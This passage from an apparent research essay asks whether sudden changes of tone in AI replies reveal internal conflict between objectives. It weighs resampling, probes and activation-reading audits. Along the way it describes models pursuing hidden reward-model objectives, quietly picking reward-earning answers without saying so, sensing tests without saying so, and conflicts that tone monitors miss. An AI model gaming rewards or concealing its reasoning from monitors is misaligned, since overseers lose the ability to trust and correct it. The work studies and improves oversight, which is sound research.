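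The same method could show whether the tone changes before or after the outcome settles. Suppose a reply about a padlock turns formal in its fifth sentence, and researchers sample ten continuations from the end of each sentence. If 3 are refusals after the first sentence, 4 after the second, 9 after the third and 10 after the fourth, the outcome was nearly settled two sentences before the tone changed. A monitor that relied on the formal sentence would date the conflict too late. If instead about 5 were refusals after the fourth sentence and all 10 after the fifth, the tone and the outcome would have changed together.

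The tone could also change first and help determine the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a hint of this in a distilled version of Llama. They fixed the first sentence of its reasoning about an identity theft request, then sampled 15 continuations. The average score was 0.98 when the model began by treating the question as its own problem to work out, and 0.00 when it began by noting that someone was asking it the question, though the two sentences had nearly the same content. Another opening that treated the question as the model's own scored only 0.18, so this difference in stance can't be the whole explanation.

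The main resampling results come from 32 prompts per model, all from the group where the reasoning changed the outcome. These prompts are useful for finding where an outcome settles, but they don't represent typical refusals.

Cutting transcripts only between sentences also makes the method less precise. Cuts at full stops would have missed the brief rise in Haiku's chance of refusing, which happened mid-sentence. Even finding the exact point where the outcome was settled would not show whether two objectives had been competing until then. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not compare the points they found with changes of tone, so it is still unknown which usually comes first.

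In reasoning models, the clearest wording that signals a conflict may appear in the reasoning, before the answer. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, reasoned about a request for help with a drug laboratory in the language of a rulebook, calling it "definitely disallowed". A monitor with access to the reasoning could detect this language before the model started its answer. But the rulebook language appeared almost immediately, so it didn't mark a change from an earlier tone.

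### One conversation of 86 turns

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) comes close to the claim about tone. Lee analysed a long conversation in Korean with a commercial model, called "Model-Z" in the paper, and sorted its 86 replies into three groups. In "normal performance", the model did the task. In "functional refusal", it said it could not do something that seemed within its abilities. In "meta-narrative", it talked about its own role, design or rules.

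Normal performance was the most common kind of reply until about turn 30. Model-Z readily judged other companies, and put the chances of one kind of Korean hiring start-up at practically zero. Asked later for similar judgments about its own provider, it said it had no access to internal documents. When Lee pointed out the difference, the model agreed that it was "an obvious inconsistency from an external point of view". Towards the end, functional refusals and talk about the model's role alternated as the most common kind of reply.

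Lee describes this pattern with a gap, G:

G = A − C

Here A is the pressure from safety policies and training, and C is the model's competence at the task. In Lee's formulas, functional refusal becomes more likely as A exceeds C, and talk about the model's role becomes more likely when the gap is large in either direction. Lee calls G an indicator of internal conflict but says it describes only visible behaviour and does not correspond to anything measured inside the model.

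Lee estimated G from the labels on the replies, so a high value can't independently confirm that the model had a conflict. One finding is also partly circular, because Lee chose a smoothing setting that gave meta-narrative replies an average predicted probability of about 0.5, and then interpreted those probabilities as a sign that the model was near a tipping point.

The formula is a poor measure of internal conflict if conflict means that two tendencies are active at once. The gap is 1 when A is 9 and C is 8, and also when A is 1 and C is 0, but only the first case has two strong tendencies. When two strong tendencies are equal, the gap is 0.

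Some of the labels are debatable too. In one reply marked as a functional refusal, the model conceded that it was natural for the user to feel pushed towards a paid product. In another, it denied that the user had found a way to manipulate its internals. Neither is a refusal in the ordinary sense, and the second may have been a correct answer.

Lee's method explains the change over time. Lee selected conversations that contained such refusals and self-descriptions, and had deliberately pressed the model about contradictions. Questions about the provider and the model's role became more common as the conversation went on, so replies on those subjects did too.

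The most striking text came at turn 80. Lee had asked the model to infer the purpose of a fictional system from the behaviour they had been discussing, and it wrote, "My goal is not trust, but reliance." By then the conversation contained many accusations of bias and manipulation, so a sinister self-description was a plausible continuation.

Lee considers a keyword filter, missing information and caution about legal risk as alternative explanations, and accepts that legal caution is compatible with the study's interpretation. A single session can show what the model wrote and that it treated its provider differently on that occasion, but without access to the model's internals, it can't show whether a tendency to criticise the provider was active when the model declined. It is also uncertain whether the subject made the difference until someone asks the same questions in fresh conversations,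 in random order, changing only the company's name.

### DeepSeek-R1 on Chinese politics

Much more text is available from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose register changes with the subject in thousands of replies. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that on many political questions it skips its usual written reasoning and gives a stock answer. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and continued in the first person plural, like a government statement.

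Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that drew stock answers from R1. In 97.3% of cases R1 gave a template with the official view or praise for China, and it openly refused in only 2.7%. A detector built to find standard refusal phrases would therefore have missed nearly all of these answers. The percentages don't show how often R1 gives stock answers to political questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that had triggered one. They also removed any prompt that one of three other models had flagged as harmful.

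A second set, with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, gives a better idea of the frequency. On 66 subjects, every response was a stock answer or a refusal. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for questions about the Great Leap Forward.

R1 gives stock answers even when people run the downloaded model privately, so the filter that seems to delete answers in DeepSeek's own app can't explain these results. But how a company deploys the model can affect its answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. R1 differed consistently from a group of mostly Western models, while the version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On American politics, neither version stood out.

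The official register can also appear in a task that has little to do with China's government. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), R1 had to answer survey questions as a person with a given background. It usually began by reasoning informally about how that person would respond. For one question about individualism, it skipped the reasoning and stopped imitating the person. Instead, it discussed the value of art and declared, "In China, we adhere to the socialist core values".

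This could be a conflict between doing the task and giving the official line, but neither study measured how probability was divided between the two. The empty reasoning suggests that the official line was dominant from the start, and there is little sign of conflict in the text.

A learned association may be enough to explain the stock answers. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, the rate of stock answers was 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. They suggest that the differences may reflect how much training emphasized each language. DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training, gave stock answers or refusals to only about 13% of the English prompts.

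They also showed how little training can create such a response. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. The model then gave stock answers or refusals to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its maths and science benchmark scores changed little. With only 10 added examples, the rate was 82% when the examples used R1's varied templates and 98.5% when they all used the same refusal sentence.

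As the researchers added more stock answers, the model also skipped its reasoning more often on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. It still answered these questions, and its answers were not necessarily wrong. A monitor that treated missing reasoning as a sign of political conflict would have raised false alarms on ordinary science questions.

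## The cases compared, and how well a tone monitor could work

Only two of the cases traced so far show both a change of tone and good evidence of internal conflict. The table sorts the main cases by outcome.

| Case | Change in the text | Evidence about internal conflict | When the tone changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, bomb puzzle | An answer turns into a refusal | Strong: split probabilities, active features, steering and a matched prompt | Most of a sentence after the conflict began | Claim holds |
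| Claude Opus 4.6, triangle problem | Calm working turns into exclamations | Fairly good: an attribution graph and a description of activations, but no steering | After the first wrong answer | Claim holds, for a memorised number |
| gpt-oss-20b, steered towards malice | Harmful reasoning turns back to safety policy | Suggestive: the researchers supplied one of the two tendencies | Not measured | Claim may hold |
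| Haiku, spelled-out question about detecting a bomb | A stock refusal replaces ordinary advice | Harmful-request features misfired; nobody measured a competing tendency | At the first word | Probable false alarm |
| Haiku trained to please reward models | A list of law schools ends in emergency advice | Steering confirmed the hidden objective, but not that it competed with another | At the end of the list | Probable false alarm |
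| Opus 4.6, message in English | The reply is in Russian | Researchers found faulty training data and signs of a wrong guess about the user | Long after "Russian" appeared in descriptions of activations | False alarm |
| ChatGPT's router, DeepSeek's filter | A formal reply appears, or a stock line replaces an answer | The cause lay outside the model | Depends on the service | False alarm, unless the model also had a conflict |
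| DeepSeek-R1, Chinese politics | Official statements replace reasoning | None measured; a learned association may be enough | Usually at the start | Probable false alarm |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, impossible programming task | None in some runs | Steering revealed a hidden influence; nobody measured a competing tendency | No shift | Possible miss |
| Opus 4.6, faulty tool | None | An attribution graph showed two values competing | No shift | Miss, perhaps within one objective |
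| Sonnet 4.5, reply that starts with the option it did not prefer | None in nearly all replies | Good: controlled comparisons, but no steering of these replies | No shift | Probable miss |
| Opus 4.6, reward for even numbers | None | Good: a matched prompt, descriptions of activations and steering | No shift | Miss |

The last row comes from a small experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, while a formula in the system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

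Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the reward and a possible test, and presented both odd and even answers as still possible. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect.

This case looks more like a conflict between objectives than the faulty-tool case does, because no number could both satisfy the user and earn the reward. But small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. A two-digit answer is also too short to show a change of tone, so no tone detector could have caught this conflict.

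Readers can't estimate error rates from the table. Researchers and companies wrote about these cases because the behaviour was odd or because they could explain it with their tools. The table also has no row for ordinary text, which probably makes up most of what models write, so nobody can use it to calculate how often a detector would raise a false alarm.

### What the two correct alarms share

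In both of the better-supported cases, the tone changed after the model had written something that exposed the problem. Haiku had restated the forbidden request in its own words. Opus 4.6 had written 48 below working that gave 24, and had begun to comment on the mismatch. In the clearest misses, the model never wrote about the problem, whether that was the tool's 492, the option it preferred or the reward for even numbers.

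A conflict may therefore affect the tone mainly when the model writes about it. If so, a tone monitor would detect written reactions to conflict and miss conflicts that the model resolves without comment. Two cases are weak evidence for this, and written reactions can also occur without conflict, as in the model's outburst over an integral.

Researchers could test the idea with the faulty tool by inserting a sentence into the model's reply noting that the tool's value differs from the model's own, then checking whether the tone changes more often. As a control, they would need to insert a similar sentence about a harmless difference, such as rounding, because the model may apologize after a remark about any discrepancy.

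Neither of the two correct alarms clearly shows a conflict between broad aims such as helpfulness and safety, though a safety team seeing either alarm would probably assume there was one.

### Detecting a refusal

Recognising a refusal is much easier than inferring a conflict from it. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, describes a small security model from Alias Robotics with an added component that classifies a finished response without generating any text. On 600 of the model's own responses, 282 of them refusals, the component had an AUROC of 0.996, meaning that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen other response 99.6% of the time.

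The classifier labelled 96.5% of the responses correctly and took 47 milliseconds for each. It could also recognise partial refusals, in which the model declines one thing and offers to explain another. Partial refusals caused most of a keyword matcher's errors.

The same model did much worse when asked to judge its own responses in words, missing 48.9% of the refusals. This may be a weakness of small models more than of self-assessment, since a far larger model from the same company judged the same responses with 94.5% accuracy. Developers should still not assume that a model that writes refusals can also report them.

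The classifier's accuracy fell to 89.0% on responses by that larger model, so it needs testing on each model it monitors. Refusals were also unusually common in the test. At one setting, the classifier missed 4.6% of refusals and wrongly flagged 2.5% of other responses. If only 100 of 10,000 responses were refusals, it would flag about 95 of them and about 248 other responses, so only 28% of its alarms would be correct. Ordinary conversations may be easier to classify than the test responses, many of which answered aggressive questions about hacking, but a larger share of alarms would still be false when refusals are rare.

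Even a perfect refusal detector would not show whether objectives had competed.

### What rare conflicts do to the alarms

Suppose a service produces a million responses, and 0.1% of them involve an internal conflict worth investigating. A tone monitor flags 60% of those responses and 2% of the rest. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Conflict | No conflict | Total |
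|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 19,980 | 20,580 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 979,020 | 979,420 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 600 of the 20,580 alarms are correct, or about 3%. A person who spent three minutes on each alarm would need more than 1,000 hours to check them all. They would find 600 conflicts and miss another 400 in responses that raised no alarm.

A flagged response is still about 29 times as likely to involve conflict as one chosen at random. But catching more conflicts would not make the alarms much more reliable. Even if the monitor flagged all 1,000 conflicts, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct. To make half of them correct while still catching 600 conflicts, its designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.06%.

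In a stress test where 10% of responses involved conflict, the same monitor would raise 60,000 correct alarms and 18,000 false ones per million responses, so 77% of the alarms would be correct. A tone monitor could therefore be useful in safety tests where conflicts are common, even if it were almost useless on ordinary traffic.

The 0.1% also depends on what counts as conflict. The study that traced Haiku's late refusal found some competing mechanisms in almost every prompt it examined. If all such competition counted as conflict, nearly every alarm would be correct, but the alarms would be uninformative because alarms raised at random would be correct about as often.

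### Probes that predict which instruction wins

Probes, which read a property directly from a model's activations, could avoid some of these problems. Zeng's 2025 probes predicted which of two contradictory instructions a model would obey. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on a harder comparison. The researchers wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in plain prose and answering in JSON, a data format. One instruction came from the developer's system prompt and the other from the user, and a program checked which one the model had followed.

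Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these tests. When there was no conflict, it followed either instruction nearly every time, so the instructions were not too difficult. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe predicted which instruction it would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for the two outcomes, so guessing would score about 0.5.

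Much of that success was possible without looking inside the model, because models follow some instructions more readily than others, whoever gives them. A classifier given only which instructions conflicted, how each side phrased them and who gave which one scored 0.80. The activations added 17 percentage points. In two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the best probes scored 0.951 and 0.930, 20 and 16 points above the same kind of baseline.

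These results show that a model's activations can be used to predict how it will resolve a conflict before any change of tone could appear. They don't establish that a probe can detect whether a conflict exists, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained their probes only on prompts that contained one. Given a harmless question about painting a shed, such a probe would still predict one resolution or the other, and even a score halfway between the two would not establish that there was a conflict.

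To detect conflict itself, a probe needs training examples without conflict. The researchers also ran prompts with only one of the instructions, which could serve as those examples. But a probe trained this way might only learn to distinguish one instruction from two. A better comparison would use pairs of instructions that the model can follow together, such as answering in JSON and using the past tense.

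A probe for one kind of conflict may also not work on another. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zeng found that the direction for conflicts between developer and user was almost perpendicular to the directions for conflicts framed in terms of authority, expertise or majority opinion. The 41 newer pairs concern format, wording, language and style, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether safety conflicts work the same way.

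The probes' accuracy is also weak evidence about cause. On four of the conflicts, Llama followed the system prompt in 13.2% of coherent replies. Steering it along the average of four probe directions raised this rate to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the rate only to 15.6% and introduced refusals and repetition.

### Probes for whether a conflict is active

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, come closer to testing whether a conflict exists. They studied models that reason about images and text, using prompts in which two sources of information disagreed. For example, a picture might contradict the text or a fact the model had learned in training. They distinguish a contradiction in the input from one that becomes active during reasoning. Across three models, active contradictions appeared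 in 78% to 90% of responses, so some contradictions in the prompt had no visible effect on the reasoning.

Their probe examined one token at a time. It correctly passed 88.7% of the tokens where no conflict was active, but missed 46.6% of those where one was. Conflict tokens made up roughly 4% to 7% of the text. At 5%, only one in five of the tokens flagged by a probe with these error rates would be a conflict token.

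Combining the readings across a whole response worked much better, and in two of the models it identified every case in which the text contradicted a learned fact. But every prompt in the set contained a contradiction, so the test again measured how well the probe could identify the kind of conflict, not whether it could detect one.

The labels also make the probe less useful for finding hidden conflicts. Tang and colleagues used a language model to mark active conflicts by reading the responses, so the probe learned to predict conflicts visible in the text. The labels would have missed any conflict that left no trace there. The conflicts were also between pieces of information, and a model can be unsure whether to believe a picture or a caption while pursuing a single objective.

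### Activation readers in audits and in production

A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, doesn't need a separate probe for each kind of conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether one could help an automated auditor investigate the version of Haiku that added emergency advice to a list of law schools. To succeed, the auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause by establishing that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

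Auditors with the autoencoder could sometimes do this without access to the model's training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach (2026) puts their success rate at 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the baselines, though at least 85% of attempts still failed. When auditors could search only the early training data, which contained documents about the reward-model errors, the search worked well by itself and the autoencoder added no benefit.

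The autoencoder helped the auditors mainly by connecting odd habits to their cause, and did not help them find many more habits. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to show an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read descriptions of the activations across that reply. This is the closest existing evidence for using odd text as a reason to look inside a model, although the auditor was looking for a hidden objective rather than a conflict between objectives.

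The result also depended on which layer the researchers trained the autoencoder on. With a later layer, its output often mentioned particular biases but not the reward models behind them.

The choice of token also matters. In another test, the researchers read 50 random tokens from each transcript, looking for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not write this. They found such signs in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But in a blackmail scenario, the readings showed less suspicion than the text. The 50 tokens were spread over thousands of tokens, and even those next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

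The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would take about 500,000 tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Linear probes take much less compute, but each one tests for a property that someone has chosen in advance. A register shift could indicate where to use the autoencoder, provided that investigators also read some distance before the shift.

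Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports in December that Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools of this kind, which translate a model's internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey also expects methods that read only a model's output and written reasoning to become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A tone monitor depends on the same visible text. Activation readers may also miss things, but they don't need the model to write about a problem first.

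### Refusals that no longer sound like refusals

Changes in safety training can also make tone less informative. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the different approach OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

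In the reinforcement learning stage, each response receives a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and another for safety, s. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose someone asks how to open a padlock without saying whose it is. With invented scores, detailed instructions for breaking in unnoticed might get h = 0.9 and s = 0.1, for a reward of 0.09. A bare "I can't assist with that request" might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.10. General advice about proving ownership and calling a locksmith might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.60. Training would then favour the advice, which needs no abrupt refusal.

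The older approach, which trained models to comply or refuse, could produce very different registers for nearly the same request. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, a model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. When the request sounded like an engineering question, o3 answered it in full. When the wording made the user's intent seem slightly more suspicious, o3 gave a stock refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

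GPT-5 withheld the dangerous details when given the engineering version. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist. Its answer still began "Sorry—I can't help with", so the new training has not removed stock refusal wording altogether. OpenAI's policy still calls for a polite refusal when a user clearly intends harm.

The researchers trained two otherwise matched models, one with each approach, to isolate the effect of this training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses per prompt. The model with the new training was safer on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes, and about as safe on the rest.

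The experiment did not measure internal conflict, so a fall in the number of tone alarms would not show whether the new training had reduced it. There may be less conflict because a limited answer satisfies both the tendency to help and the tendency to avoid harm. Or the two tendencies may still favour incompatible continuations, while the model settles between them in an even tone.

### Using a shift to trigger other checks

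A sudden change of tone is too weak to count as a finding on its own, but it can help a team decide which responses to examine. The team should start with the easiest checks, using logs to see whether a different model wrote the reply, the service added hidden instructions, or a filter replaced the text. Often one of these explains the change, and the investigation can end there.

If the team cannot explain the shift from the logs, it can sample new continuations from several points before the shift. In the padlock reply, the chance of a refusal after "you're in luck." was 25%, so 20 continuations from that point would contain about five refusals. The chance of getting none would be about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). If nearly all the continuations from a point had the same outcome, the team would try earlier points until it found one where the outcomes varied.

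An open outcome can also result from ordinary uncertainty, so the team would next check the activations for both suspected tendencies at the point where the outcome was open. They would then steer each tendency to see whether the reply changed as expected. Steering takes the most work, so they would reserve it for the most important cases.

Even an imperfect second check could remove most of the false alarms. Suppose an activation check keeps 80% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones. Of the 20,580 alarms in the invented example, it would keep 480 correct and 999 false ones, so about a third of the remaining alarms would be correct. This calculation assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated. If unusual text tends to cause errors in both, more false alarms would remain.

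A team should also check some responses without a shift, because the procedure would miss every conflict that left the tone unchanged.

To test whether tone adds any information about internal conflict, researchers would need a model whose activations they can read and steer. They would fix the tone detector's threshold in advance and run it on a large random sample of ordinary responses. One group would mark shifts in tone from the text alone. A second group would test for internal conflict without seeing those marks or using tone as evidence. The second group would count a conflict only if the model could have gone either way, both tendencies were active, and steering either one changed the result.

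The researchers would then compare four ways of choosing which responses to check: by tone, by an activation probe, by both together, and at random. They would check the same number of responses under each method and count the confirmed conflicts. In the invented example, 1,000 random checks would find about one conflict, and 1,000 checks of flagged responses would find about 29. The tone detector would be worth running if, among responses with similar probe readings, those with a tone shift more often turned out to involve conflict, but not if the probe found the same conflicts without it.

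Estimating how many conflicts the monitor misses would be harder. Only about 0.04% of the unflagged responses in the example involve conflict, so 5,000 random checks would find about two. Checking the unflagged responses with high probe readings would find more, but not the conflicts that the probe also missed. The researchers could partly estimate how many both methods miss by using pairs of matched prompts, only one of which creates a known conflict. Because these prompts are artificial, they would give more reliable evidence of which kinds of conflict the methods can miss than of how often they miss them in ordinary use.

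The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment after major changes in training. A detector tuned to o3's blunt refusals, for example, could have a very different error rate on GPT-5's partial answers.
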